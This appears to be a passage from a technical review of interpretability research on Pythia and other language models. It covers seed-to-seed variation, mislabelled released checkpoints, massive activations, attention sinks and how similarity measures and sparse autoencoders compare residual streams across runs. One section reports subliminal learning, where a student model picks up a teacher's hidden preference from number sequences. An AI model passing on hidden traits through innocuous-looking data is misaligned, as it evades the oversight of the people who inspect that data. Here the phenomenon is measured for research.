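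A researcher who had only seed 4 could have found an abrupt change late in the run in almost any statistic of the residual stream, and described it as a training phase of 410M models. The change would also have seemed to depend on size, because none of the smaller models' runs shows it. With only the original run, the same researcher would have concluded that training at this size is smooth. Even ten runs don't establish how common the problem is, because two failures in ten are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent.

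It would also have been hard to catch the problem early. A regression on the number of checkpoints each run spent in each state reproduced the final accuracy of the 410M runs almost perfectly (R² = 0.99), but a close fit is easy to get with ten runs, five counts and two extreme cases. When the regression used only the first part of training, its predictions failed unless that part covered at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps.

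The healthy 410M runs also varied in when they first changed state. The average was step 18,000, with a standard deviation of 22,600 steps, compared with 700 or less at the other sizes. These dates are also uncertain, because the paper's text puts the second and third transitions before step 10,000, while its table puts them between steps 18,000 and 73,000.

*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) estimated how far each training example moved a model towards its final weights. Literary texts were relatively more important early in training, and scientific and technical texts later on. Of the three 410M runs with new seeds that the paper examined, seed 3, one of the outliers, did not fit this pattern. Researchers who use the 410M runs can report results with and without seeds 3 and 4. The loss spikes justify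 treating these seeds separately, and this criterion doesn't depend on the residual-stream pattern under study.

### Separating initial weights from data

The fifty runs can't show whether a difference comes from the initial weights or from the data, because the seed changes both. For the 160M model, van der Wal and colleagues therefore released six more runs. According to the notes on the collection page of van der Wal and colleagues, three differ from the original only in the data seed and three only in the weight seed. Together with the ordinary runs, they should form a two-by-two design:

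| | Original data order | New data order |
|---|---|---|
| Original initial weights | Pythia-160M | data-seed 1 to 3 |
| New initial weights | weight-seed 1 to 3 | seeds 1 to 3 |

Write y(i, j) for a measurement on the run with initial weights i and data order j, where 0 stands for the original. The effect of new weights alone is y(1, 0) − y(0, 0), and the effect of new data alone is y(0, 1) − y(0, 0). The fourth cell shows whether the two simply add up:

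interaction = y(1, 1) − y(1, 0) − y(0, 1) + y(0, 0)

For example, suppose that one direction holds 20 percent of the variance in the original run, 26 percent with new weights and 21 percent with new data order. If the effects add up, the direction should hold 27 percent in the run with both changes. If it holds 35 percent, the interaction is 8 points, and the total change can't be divided into separate effects of each seed. The calculation only works if the run with both changes has the same weights as the new-weights run and the same data order as the new-data run.

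Even in a perfect set of three runs per factor, a pattern found in all three would only support the claim that more than 37 percent of such runs have it, by the calculation in the previous section. Comparing how much the two factors matter is even harder. With three runs each and normally distributed measurements, one factor's standard deviation would have to be about six times the other's for the difference to be significant at the 5 percent level. The weight-seed runs also all share one data order, so they can't show whether initial weights matter as much under another.

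### What the released 160M weights contain

The actual runs do not match the table. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compared the released checkpoints with those of Pythia-160M. At step 0, the weight-seed models had different random weights, as expected, but at step 1 their weights were identical to Pythia-160M's, so something had apparently reset them.

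We can check which weights the finished models started from by looking at the embedding matrix, which has spare rows for tokens that never occur in the training data. Training shrinks these rows by a constant factor without changing their direction. In all three weight-seed models, the final rows pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the rows at step 1. The runs labelled weight-seed therefore vary neither the initial weights nor the data order.

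They aren't copies of Pythia-160M, however. Adam keeps a running average of past gradients, which apparently still contained a gradient from the discarded weights. The next update had a cosine similarity of only 0.67 with the corresponding update in Pythia-160M, while identical runs should have given a value close to 1. By the end of training, the weight-seed models were about as far from Pythia-160M in weight space as the data-seed models were.

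The data-seed models have the original initial weights and a different data order. Their data orders were supposed to match those of seeds 1 to 3, but Tang and colleagues checked which rare tokens each run had not yet seen at its early checkpoints and found that the orders differed. The data-seed runs can still show the effect of changing the data order, but they can't be used to calculate the interaction between data order and initial weights.

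The step-0 checkpoint of a weight-seed model is therefore not a valid untrained control for residual-stream studies, because the run did not continue from those weights. Any comparison that treats the three models as different initializations will also underestimate the effect of initialization. Nishida and colleagues, who published two months before the check, found very similar dynamics in the weight-seed runs and somewhat more variation in the data-seed runs, and cautiously suggested that data order may matter more than initial weights. Since the weight-seed runs differ by a small disturbance in the first updates, the result shows only that new data changed the dynamics more than that disturbance did.

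To study subliminal learning, Tang and colleagues trained replacement models with new initial weights and the original data order. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a preference (say, for dogs) by training on number sequences from a teacher model that has it. The table gives the share of student runs whose preference exceeded that of every control, and the median gain among those runs.

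| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Shared initial weights seem to help transfer more than a shared data order. The new data order may not explain most of the drop from 35.3 to 6.0 points in the first two rows, because merely repeating a run may reduce transfer about as much on this measure. Tang and colleagues retrained Pythia-160M with its original seed and the original version of the software, but on 8 graphics processors instead of 32. This changes the order in which the computer adds up numbers, and the rounding differences accumulate. Transfer between the original and this rerun was only about as strong as between models with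 the same initial weights and different data orders.

A second rerun, with newer software, differed more because that software reduced the learning rate on a different schedule. An identical-seed rerun is therefore a useful baseline for seed comparisons, though few suites include one. These results concern how well models pass on a preference, and the relative size of seed and rerun differences could change for the geometry of the residual stream.

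The relative effect of the two kinds of seed differs in other models. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) used five model seeds and three data-shuffling seeds. Neither affected accuracy on familiar kinds of input, but both mattered about equally on unfamiliar kinds, with differences of over 90 percent in the most extreme cases. There is probably no general rule for which seed matters more, so each pattern needs its own test.

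### The wrong seed 0 at 14M and 31M

At the two smallest sizes, the comparison between seeds also involves a change of corpus. According to EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M* model card, the model at the card's address before 27 February 2026 had been trained on the deduplicated Pile. EleutherAI then moved it to a new address and replaced it with a model trained on the standard Pile. The *Pythia-31M* card has the same correction.

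Seeds 1 to 9 used the standard Pile. PolyPythias (2025) links to the two old addresses for seed 0 at 14M and 31M, so its results at those sizes almost certainly include a model trained on different data. The collection page of van der Wal and colleagues still lists the deduplicated models before seeds 1 to 9 at these two sizes, but lists the standard model first at the three larger sizes.

One deviating run may not matter much for averages over ten runs. It matters more for the agreement scores, because each score compares a run with seed 0. At 14M and 31M, all nine comparisons therefore mix the effect of the seed with that of the corpus. A researcher can avoid this by using only seeds 1 to 9. If all nine show a pattern, the lower bound on its frequency is 0.72, only slightly lower than the 0.74 for ten runs. The other option is to use the corrected seed 0, but it would be worth checking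 first which version of the training software produced it.

The correction also means that the same line of code now loads different weights than it did in January 2026. Checkpoints are usually loaded by model name and branch, such as "step3000", and the owner of a repository can change the contents of either. A commit hash is a string computed from the exact contents, so it always identifies the same weights. If a paper reports the hash for every model and checkpoint, readers can identify the weights it used even after a correction.

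Pinning a revision wouldn't have revealed the problem with the weight-seed runs, whose files were mislabelled from the start. To catch such an error, a researcher has to inspect the weights, for instance by checking that two supposedly different initializations still differ at step 1. Documentation can also be out of date. The card for EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M-deduped* still describes the moved model as having no counterpart trained on the standard Pile.

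### Same behaviour, different layer

Even with correct labels, a pattern can appear in every run but in a different place each time. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how Pythia models handle words with several meanings, such as "lamb", which is food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". They measured the distance between a model's vectors for the same word in two sentences and tested how well these distances predicted human ratings of how related the two uses are. In the main 14M model, the distances explained 15 percent of the variation in the ratings, compared with 52 percent in the 410M model. The 14M model had nearly reached its final level by step 2,000.

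Rivière and Trott also looked for attention heads that connect the ambiguous word to the word that clarifies it. In the main 14M model, the strongest such head was in layer 3. Disabling it and a second head in that layer worsened the fit between the distances and the human ratings more than disabling two other heads in the layer did.

They then repeated the search in seeds 1 to 9. In every run, the fit with human ratings changed sharply at similar checkpoints, and the largest changes in attention came between steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the strongest head was in layer 3 in roughly half the runs and in layer 4 in the others.

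If a run's key head is in layer 4, the residual stream after layer 3 does not yet contain its output. A researcher who compared all nine runs after layer 3 could report the pattern as seed-specific, even though every run has it after layer 4. Searching all layers for the best match avoids this mistake, but the researcher has to search the controls the same way, because a wider search also finds more chance matches.

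The seed changed the packing of the documents as well as the initial weights, although Rivière and Trott describe the nine runs as trained on the same sequence of tokens. The difference in layer could therefore come from the data as well as from the initial weights. Rivière and Trott's main model, downloaded before the 2026 correction, was trained on the deduplicated Pile. This slightly strengthens the finding of shared timing, since it holds across both versions of the corpus.

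The finding is not fully independent of Trott's result on previous-token heads, which also formed in layer 3 or 4 of the 14M model. In the original sentences, the clarifying word comes directly before the ambiguous one. When Rivière and Trott inserted words between the two, as in "friendly sort of lamb", the strongest head in the main model attended mostly to "of". That head may be a previous-token head that happens to help with this task. They disabled heads only in the main 14M and 410M models, so whether the layer-4 heads have the same function in the other runs is untested.

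## Massive activations: a pattern that recurs across models

In most trained language models, a few values in the residual stream are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) named them massive activations and, as a rule of thumb, counts a value as massive if its absolute size is above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median of its layer. These activations occur in a few fixed coordinates, usually on the first token, and hardly change with the text.

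A massive activation is a single number at one token and one coordinate, whereas the outlier coordinates that some other studies count are large on many tokens. Massive activations need not occur in outlier coordinates. LLaMA2-7B has 10 outlier coordinates and LLaMA2-13B has 25, and none of them contains the massive activations.

### From an early write to a late cancellation

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how the values arise in the Llama and Qwen models. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 blocks, it happens in three steps:

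1. The feedforward layer of block 2 writes extreme values into a few coordinates of the first token.
2. The residual connection carries them forward. Later blocks add to the same coordinates, but their additions are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller.
3. The feedforward layer of block 31 writes values of similar size and opposite sign, which cancels them.

Other models show the same pattern at slightly different depths. In Qwen3 8B, block 7 of 36 writes the massive activations and the last two blocks cancel them.

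For an affected coordinate k, the output of the writing layer is approximately

λ_k (s · h)²

where h is the layer's normalized input, λ_k is a large constant and s is a direction that is nearly the same for all affected coordinates. Because of the square, an input with ten times the projection on s produces a hundred times the output. The shared direction also explains why the affected coordinates become large together and in fixed proportions.

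The first token reliably triggers massive activations because it can attend only to itself, so the attention layer applies the same linear map to it whatever the text. Sun and colleagues tried every vocabulary item in first position, and over 98 percent of items produced massive activations in all seven models. Periods and line breaks can also trigger them, since they attend mostly to themselves in early blocks.

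These massive activations then affect attention. Each layer normalizes its input, and dividing the first token's vector by its very large length makes it almost the same in every text. Many attention heads direct most of their attention to this token, a pattern called an attention sink.

The formula applies to the gated feedforward layers of Llama and Qwen, which GPT-2 and Pythia lack. But when Sun and colleagues trained 7B models from scratch, the largest value was 3,369 in an ungated model and 3,818 in the gated one. In a model with only attention layers, the largest value was 637, and it built up over several layers. Two models can therefore have similar spikes with different origins.

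### Step 0 and later checkpoints

Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, followed the pattern through training in nine Pythia models, from 14M to 12B parameters, with at least 37 checkpoints each. For every layer they measured

r = largest absolute value / median absolute value

and averaged it over ten text sequences. There were no massive activations at step 0, so the untrained architecture does not produce them. By the end of training, the highest ratio was 83 in the 14M model, 2,350 in the 1.4B model and 3,200 in the 12B model. The smallest model misses the usual thresholds by a wide margin, so the authors dropped them and tracked the largest value at every size.

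They fitted each layer's history with a curve of five parameters:

f(t) = A e^(−λx) log x + K, with x = γt + t₀

Here t is the training step. The logarithm produces a fast rise that slows down, and the exponential brings the curve back towards K. In the first one to three layers and the last one or two, the ratio rose quickly, peaked within roughly the first 60,000 steps and then fell. In the middle layers it was still rising at step 143,000. In the 16-layer Pythia-1B, for example, only layers 1, 2, 3 and 16 peaked early. This division between layers is less clear in models below 410M parameters. The 2.8B model has noisier curves, and early peaks occur at different depths in the 1B and 12B models.

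The curve fits well, with an average R² of 0.984 over 188 layers, but this was measured on the same checkpoints used to fit the parameters, so it doesn't show how accurately the curve forecasts. The paper's tables are also inconsistent about which scores belong to which model sizes. The lowest score, 0.93, is listed for the 14M model in one table and the 160M model in another, which makes the claim that larger models follow the curve more closely uncertain.

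The ratio's standard error of about 2 percent measures only variation between the ten input sequences. Each size had only one training run, so the study did not test whether another seed would change the step, layers or height of the peak.

This also weakens the conclusion that the architecture governs the curves. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues predicted the five parameters from features such as depth, width and number of heads. They predicted K well (R² of 0.85) but barely predicted γ (0.06), which strongly affects when the peak occurs. With one run per size, any difference between sizes could instead be a difference between runs. The held-out layers came from the same nine runs as the layers used for fitting, so testing on them could not rule this out.

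The ratio of the largest activation to the median can rise even while the largest activation is shrinking. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, trained a 51M model in which the ratio in layer 5 climbed to about 400, although the largest value had peaked near step 20,000, because the median was falling faster. If the largest value drops from 100 to 90 while the median drops from 0.5 to 0.3, the ratio rises from 200 to 300. The same may be happening in the middle layers of Pythia.

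The timing of the peak also depends on the training recipe. Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every update. McClendon and colleagues varied its strength in continued training of the 51M model and found that stronger decay made the massive activation peak earlier and lower. The peak's height was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the decay strength, so quadrupling the decay roughly halved the peak. Massive activations in two models of equal size could therefore peak at different times just because the models were trained with different weight decay.

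### Other seeds: some coordinate, but not the same one

"Some coordinate has a massive activation" and "coordinate 357 has a massive activation" are separate claims, and repeated runs support only the first. McClendon and colleagues list the three largest coordinates on the token that acts as the attention sink:

| Model | Seed | Three largest coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | original | 357, 130, 966 |
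| Pythia-410M | 1 | 110, 345, 27 |
| Pythia-410M | 2 | 424, 584, 216 |
| 51M model | 1337 | 207, 399, 308 |
| 51M model | 2024 | 263, 114, 399 |

The Pythia runs have no coordinate in common. If three of the 1,024 coordinates were chosen at random for each run, there would be no overlap about 97 percent of the time. The two 51M runs share coordinate 399. At a width of 512, a match would occur by chance about 2 percent of the time, but a single match is weak evidence for a preferred coordinate.

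Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, independently found 130, 357 and 966 in the original Pythia-410M, using different texts. This confirms the measurement for that set of weights but provides no evidence about other runs.

One disagreeing run is enough to refute the claim that the recipe fixes the coordinates, but showing that every run has massive activations takes many more. Besides the original run, the table has two new 410M runs, neither of which is among those with loss spikes. Both have the pattern, which gives a lower bound of only 22 percent on the share of runs that have it. McClendon and colleagues also examined reruns at 70M and 160M, and the presence of the pattern in so many separately trained models makes it likely that most runs have it.

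Within a run, the coordinates with massive activations settle early. In the original Pythia-410M, the three coordinates that were largest at the end of training had held the top three ranks since about step 4,000, or 8 billion tokens. In the first 51M run, the largest coordinate changed from 221 to 308 to 207 and stayed there from about step 5,000, or 0.25 billion tokens. The number of large coordinates, the layer where they first appear and the position of the sink token also varied between seeds. McClendon and colleagues describe the massive activation as a role that different coordinates can fill. It is unknown whether the initial weights or the data determine which coordinate fills it, because the Pythia seeds change both.

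### Other families

Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, applied the original thresholds to models from several families and found massive activations in most of them. The clearest exception was OLMo-2-1124-7B, which had none. Ai2's earlier model of the same size, OLMo-7B-0724, did have them, so equal-size models from the same developer can evidently differ in whether they have massive activations.

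Normalization is the most likely cause. Like Olmo 3, OLMo 2 normalizes each layer's output, which limits how much one layer can add to the residual stream. When Sun and colleagues added a similar step to their 7B model, the largest value fell from 3,818 to 520. But Ai2 also changed other parts of the recipe between the two OLMo versions, so comparing them can't isolate the cause.

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) seems to confirm the exception, with values of at most 30 to 40 in OLMo-1124-7B compared with about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. But it reports equally low values for Llama-3-8B, where Li found massive activations at coordinates 788, 1384 and 4062. Perhaps the paper's measurements left out the first token.

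Whether a model shows massive activations can also depend on the input. Owen and colleagues found them in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B only when they put the special start-of-text token before the sentence. The threshold can matter too. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) describes a model whose largest value is only 38.5, so it has no massive activations by the usual definition, but it still has an outlier coordinate, 1572, that is larger than all others across tokens.

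Even when two model families share the pattern, it may serve a different function in each. Li set the three largest coordinates to a constant throughout the stream. In Llama-3-8B, the average share of attention on the first token fell from 0.675 to 0.049. In GPT-2 it stayed at 0.55, and in Pythia-410M it rose from 0.64 to 0.71. Prediction loss increased sharply in all three models, so the coordinates affected prediction in each, but they supported the attention sink only in Llama. The test used eight sequences and fixed only three coordinates, so other coordinates may maintain the sink in GPT-2 and Pythia.

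### Functional, or an artifact of the design?

Researchers disagree about whether transformers need massive activations. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) tested one version of the view that they are an artifact. An ordinary residual stream has to hold both working memory and the final answer, and massive activations might be a workaround for this conflict. If so, a model with a separate stream for the answer should not develop them there.

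Vemula's architecture has a scratch stream D, which layers can write to and erase from, and a protected stream C, which layers can only add to:

C(ℓ) = C(ℓ − 1) + c(ℓ) · P(D(ℓ))

Here ℓ counts attention and feedforward layers separately, c(ℓ) is a learned gate between 0 and 1, and P is a learned map. By the end of training, the model makes its predictions from C alone. Vemula trained models with 160M and 290M parameters and compared them with a standard transformer and with one that normalizes attention queries and keys (QK-norm), which reduces outliers. These are the results at 290M:

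| Stream | Largest coordinate | Layers where it is largest | Size ratio | First-token concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 828 | 92% | 28.3 | 1.01 |
| QK-norm | 550 | 50% | 6.8 | 0.13 |
| Protected (C) | 22 | 58% | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| Protected, stronger penalty on additions | 22 | 96% | 6.3 | 4.69 |
| Scratch (D) | 22 | 50% | 17.8 | 2.63 |

The size ratio is the average absolute value of the largest coordinate divided by that of the median coordinate. First-token concentration is the largest coordinate's size on the first token divided by its average size over all tokens. The protected stream's outlier was smaller than the standard model's but much more concentrated on the first token. The 160M model gave a similar result, with a ratio of 13 and a concentration of 3.04. Vemula concludes that the model rebuilds the outlier wherever it reads its answer, and that massive activations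 are therefore probably functional.

The experiment supports a weaker claim. C consists of added copies of D, passed through a map that starts out as the identity. An outlier at coordinate 22 of D will therefore enter C at the same coordinate unless training removes it, so copying could explain the result even if the outlier isn't needed in C. The stronger penalty makes C change less often, so C will tend to keep the same largest coordinate from layer to layer.

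The standard model is also an awkward baseline because it lacked the usual first-token pattern. Its concentration of 1.01 means that its outlier was about as large on the first token as elsewhere. Each configuration had only one seed, so chance could account for some of the differences.

Removing the values from trained models provides further evidence that they serve a function. When Owen and colleagues set them to zero in the layer where they first appear, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose from 5.1 to about 9,000 in LLaMA-2-7B and from 10.9 to 110 in Falcon-7B, but only from 5.49 to 5.52 in Gemma-3-12B. Replacing the values with their averages was mostly harmless, as one would expect if other layers rely on them as constants.

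In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) found that zeroing the six largest activations in Pythia-160M cut accuracy from 41 to 21 percent, while zeroing six random ones barely changed it. With the largest six zeroed, the share of predictions that survived small, deliberately chosen changes to the token embeddings fell from 6.6 to 1.0 percent. They argue that massive activations make a network less sensitive to such changes. They also found massive activations in image classifiers without attention layers.

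However, a trained model can depend on a feature that it could have done without. Training a model that never develops the feature tests more directly whether it is necessary. Sun and colleagues' standard 7B model had a perplexity of 10.1. A version with output normalization added had a perplexity of 9.8, and sinks were almost as common. In another variant, which replaced normalization with a function applied to each coordinate separately, the largest value was 153, perplexity was 10.0 and sinks were more common. Owen and colleagues combined two changes to the training of a 1B Llama-style model and reduced the largest value from 1,416 to 158, while average benchmark accuracy rose from 50.3 to 52.0 percent.

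These results favor the view that massive activations are an avoidable product of normalizing each layer's input, and that models which develop them come to rely on them. Vemula's experiment tested a different hypothesis, that the double use of the stream causes them. Its result does not contradict this view, because the split-stream model still normalizes each layer's input. Vemula's QK-norm model also suggests that the outliers are unnecessary, since it reached about the same loss with a much smaller one.

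*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) offers a plausible account in which massive activations regulate training. Many later tokens attend to the first one, so large gradients collect there, and normalization scales these down in proportion to the size of the first token's vector. When McClendon and colleagues removed large coordinates one at a time, the gradient changed in line with the size of the whole vector, whichever coordinate they removed. If massive activations do serve this function, any set of large coordinates can serve it, which would explain why the indices differ between seeds.

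### How one token can dominate a similarity score

Massive activations also interfere with comparisons of everything else in the stream. Suppose two invented models with two coordinates each read the same five tokens:

| Token | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| The | (100, 0) | (0, 80) |
| cats | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| dog | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| oaks | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |
| elm | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) |

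Apart from the first token, model A separates animals from trees, while model B separates plural from singular. A common way to compare two models is to calculate, within each one, the dot product of every pair of token vectors. This gives a table K for model A and a table L for model B, and the similarity score is

S = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²)

The score does not depend on which coordinates the models use. For the four nouns alone it is 0, because the two groupings are unrelated. Including the first token gives K an entry of 10,000 and L one of 6,400, while all other entries are 1, −1 or 0, so the score rises above 0.999999. Subtracting each coordinate's average first, as the widely used measure CKA (centered kernel alignment) does, gives almost the same result.

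Including the first token can also make two models look less similar than they are. If model B treats the nouns exactly as model A does but has an ordinary first token, (1, 0), the score is 0.24 with the first token and 1 without it. This error could occur when comparing an early checkpoint with a late one, or OLMo with OLMo 2.

Something similar happens in real models. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that in GPT-2, two tokens in first position have an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) averaged vectors over all tokens of a text and got similarities near 1.000 even for random pairs of words. The table above shows why. Averaging "The" with "cats" in model A gives (50, 0.5), averaging it with "oaks" gives (50, −0.5), and the cosine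 between the two averages is 0.9998.

The distortion probably grows during training. McClendon and colleagues report that in Pythia-410M, the three largest coordinates made up 55 percent of the sink token's squared length at step 16,000 and 99 percent at the end of training. Two runs could appear to converge over this period merely because spikes came to dominate in both.

Excluding the first token removes the largest source of error but may not be enough, because the sink is not always in first position and periods or line breaks can also carry massive activations. It is safer to find and exclude tokens with unusually long vectors. In image networks, *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) found that a few inputs with very large activations made whole groups of layers look alike, and that removing them eliminated the effect.

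Removing tokens can't correct for a coordinate that is large on every token. Cárdenas Piepereit compared the middle layers of Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5-base after excluding the first token. CKA was about 0.81 for untrained versions of the two models and about 0.014 for the trained ones, and Procrustes alignment also gave higher similarity for the untrained pair. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this to a few very large coordinates. A measure that only checks whether tokens have the same nearest neighbours in both models gave the opposite order, with 0.05 to 0.06 for the untrained pair and 0.18 to 0.30 for the trained pair.

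## Do residual-stream coordinates mean the same thing in two runs?

The largest massive activations in Pythia-410M occur at different coordinates in different seeds, but we can infer little from this about the other thousand or so coordinates. If coordinate 100 tracks the past tense in one run, coordinate 731 might track it in another, or hundreds of coordinates might each carry a little of the information, so that none corresponds to coordinate 100.

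Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about whether single coordinates correspond across runs. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, concludes that the coordinates of two runs differ by a uniformly random rotation, which would leave single coordinates without counterparts. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, conclude that single coordinates do correspond across models, slightly better than randomly rotated axes would. The papers used different measures, and most of the disagreement comes from differences in what those measures can detect.

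### Three measures and what they ignore

Suppose two models read the same texts. Let X hold the first model's activations, with one row per token and one column per coordinate, and let Y hold the second model's activations in the same layout. Each column has its mean subtracted. The norm ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Linear CKA is the similarity score from the previous section, applied to these centered activations. It can be written as

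CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

and runs from 0 to 1. Rotating Y changes none of the three norms, so CKA ignores rotation.

Procrustes alignment finds the orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) that brings Y as close as possible to X:

R = the orthogonal matrix O that minimizes ‖YO − X‖

The solution is R = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of YᵀX. The sum of the singular values, divided by ‖X‖ · ‖Y‖, is a similarity score between 0 and 1. This score also stays the same when Y is rotated, since only R changes. Unlike CKA, the method produces a matrix, R, that can map a direction from one model to the other.

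Best-match correlation compares single units, in this case single coordinates. For each coordinate j of Y, the researcher finds the coordinate i(j) of X that correlates with it most strongly, in either direction, on one set of texts. The score is the average correlation of these pairs on other texts:

s = (1/d) Σ_j σ_j · corr(X_i(j), Y_j)

Here d is the number of coordinates in Y, and σ_j is 1 or −1, depending on the sign of the correlation in the first set. The score depends on the native axes but not on how the coordinates are numbered.

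For a small example, let the first model place four tokens at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The second model differs by a single change, and the same four tokens serve for matching and scoring:

| Change in the second model | Linear CKA | Procrustes score | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two coordinates swap places | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotation by 45 degrees | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| One coordinate triples in size | 0.78 | 0.89 | 1 |

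Best match detects rotation, which CKA ignores, but misses stretching, which CKA detects, so it is not simply a stricter version of CKA.

### Are residual streams more stable than attention heads?

For *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-style models in 26 configurations. Twenty-four had 2, 4 or 8 layers and varied in the number of heads, the optimizer and whether the model had feedforward layers. They trained each of these with 50 seeds. The other two configurations were versions of GPT-2 small, with five seeds each.

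To compare heads, they recorded each head's attention map, the table of how much each token attends to each earlier one, on 100 prompts. For each head, they calculated the cosine similarity between its maps and those of every head in the same layer of another run, kept the highest value and averaged over runs. In one 8-layer model, this average fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were generally the least stable.

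One study compared residual streams using centered kernel alignment (CKA) and found higher scores than for the attention heads in every configuration. It concludes that the stream is comparatively stable and may be a better place than the heads to look for universal structure.

The two scores are probably not comparable. The head score measures whether each head has a single counterpart, while CKA compares the geometry of the stream as a whole. In the 45-degree example above, the same pair of streams scores 1 on CKA and 0.71 on best match, so the choice of measure alone can produce a gap of this size.

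The two scores also have different chance levels, and the paper reports neither. Attention weights are never negative, and many heads attend mostly to the first token. If two heads both put 80 percent of their attention there and the remaining 20 percent on different tokens, their cosine similarity is still 0.94. CKA can be high because both streams contain embeddings of the same tokens and often a very long first-token vector. Bali and colleagues used a version of CKA that converts distances into similarities between 0 and 1, which limits the influence of a single long vector. But first tokens could still form a separate cluster in both models and raise the score.

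A fairer test would use the same measure for both, for example by applying CKA to the combined output of a layer's heads and to the stream. The paper's comparison of optimizers doesn't have this problem because it uses the head score throughout. AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately, made heads more stable in the 8-layer and 12-layer models while hardly changing prediction error.

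### One dictionary, nine runs

McCann tested whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on one run works on another. The main experiment used the nine new Pythia-70M seeds that van der Wal and colleagues released, with seed 1 as the reference. These models have a width of 512, and the SAEs had 4,096 features, eight times the width. McCann recorded activations at seven points in the residual stream, on 256 sequences of 256 tokens each.

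The test score is explained variance:

EV = 1 − (sum of squared reconstruction errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and predicting the mean activation every time scores 0. A score of −2.11 means the squared error is 3.11 times that of predicting the mean. McCann applied the SAE from seed 1 to the other runs, first directly and then after a Procrustes rotation. The table gives the range over the seven points and the results of a second test, which compares how strongly each feature responds to the same tokens in two runs.

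| Measure | Without rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Average correlation of feature strengths | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Features with a correlation above 0.5 | 0 to 8% | 15 to 51% |

Without rotation, explained variance was negative at every point from the output of the third block onward. McCann obtained similar results with a 104,000-parameter toy model that tracks nested brackets, where explained variance after rotation was between 0.976 and 0.990.

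The toy model shows that high explained variance is easy to achieve, which makes the recovery less impressive than it looks. When McCann gave the toy model's SAE random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, it reconstructed them with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98. McCann presents this as evidence of how badly the unrotated activations did. It also means that a rotation could score high merely by aligning the directions in which the two streams vary most, even if their features were unrelated.

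The feature correlations are harder to obtain this way, and they are much lower. A correlation of 0.25 to 0.44 corresponds to 6 to 19 percent of the variance in a feature's strength. One rotation recovers some shared structure, but much of what the features respond to does not carry over. McCann attributes most of the mismatch to rotation but acknowledges a remaining difference that no rotation removes.

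The paper doesn't mention excluding first tokens, which often have massive activations. Explained variance is a ratio of squares, so a few of these activations can dominate it. If they occur at different coordinates in each run, they could cause part of the failure without rotation and part of the recovery after rotation.

### Dictionaries that match too well

McCann also trained a separate SAE on each run and compared the SAEs' dictionary directions in native coordinates. At intermediate layers, at least 99 percent of features had a counterpart in the other run's dictionary with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the best matches averaged 0.91 to 0.93. This result, too, is hard to reconcile with a random rotation.

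If the second run's activations are a rotated copy of the first run's, y = xRᵀ, then its dictionary should be a rotated copy too. Ignoring the constant term,

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …  becomes  y ≈ z₁(d₁Rᵀ) + z₂(d₂Rᵀ) + …

After a random rotation, the new directions are unrelated to the old ones. The best match among N random directions in d dimensions has an average cosine of at most about

√(2 ln N / d) = √(2 ln 4096 / 512) ≈ 0.18

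and the actual average is closer to 0.16. A best match above 0.9 for nearly every feature is incompatible with dictionaries that follow a random rotation.

McCann's explanation for the puzzle is that the decoders, which hold the directions d, agree, while the encoder, which computes the feature strengths z, reads from a rotated frame. But the encoder and decoder work in the coordinates of the same stream, so a rotation should affect both.

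More likely, all the SAEs started from the same random directions, and training moved most of those directions only a little. The dictionaries would then resemble each other whatever the two language models had learned. This is an inference, since the paper does not give the SAEs' initialization seeds. Retraining one SAE with a different seed would be an easy test. If the explanation is right and the rotation is random, the average best match should drop to around 0.16.

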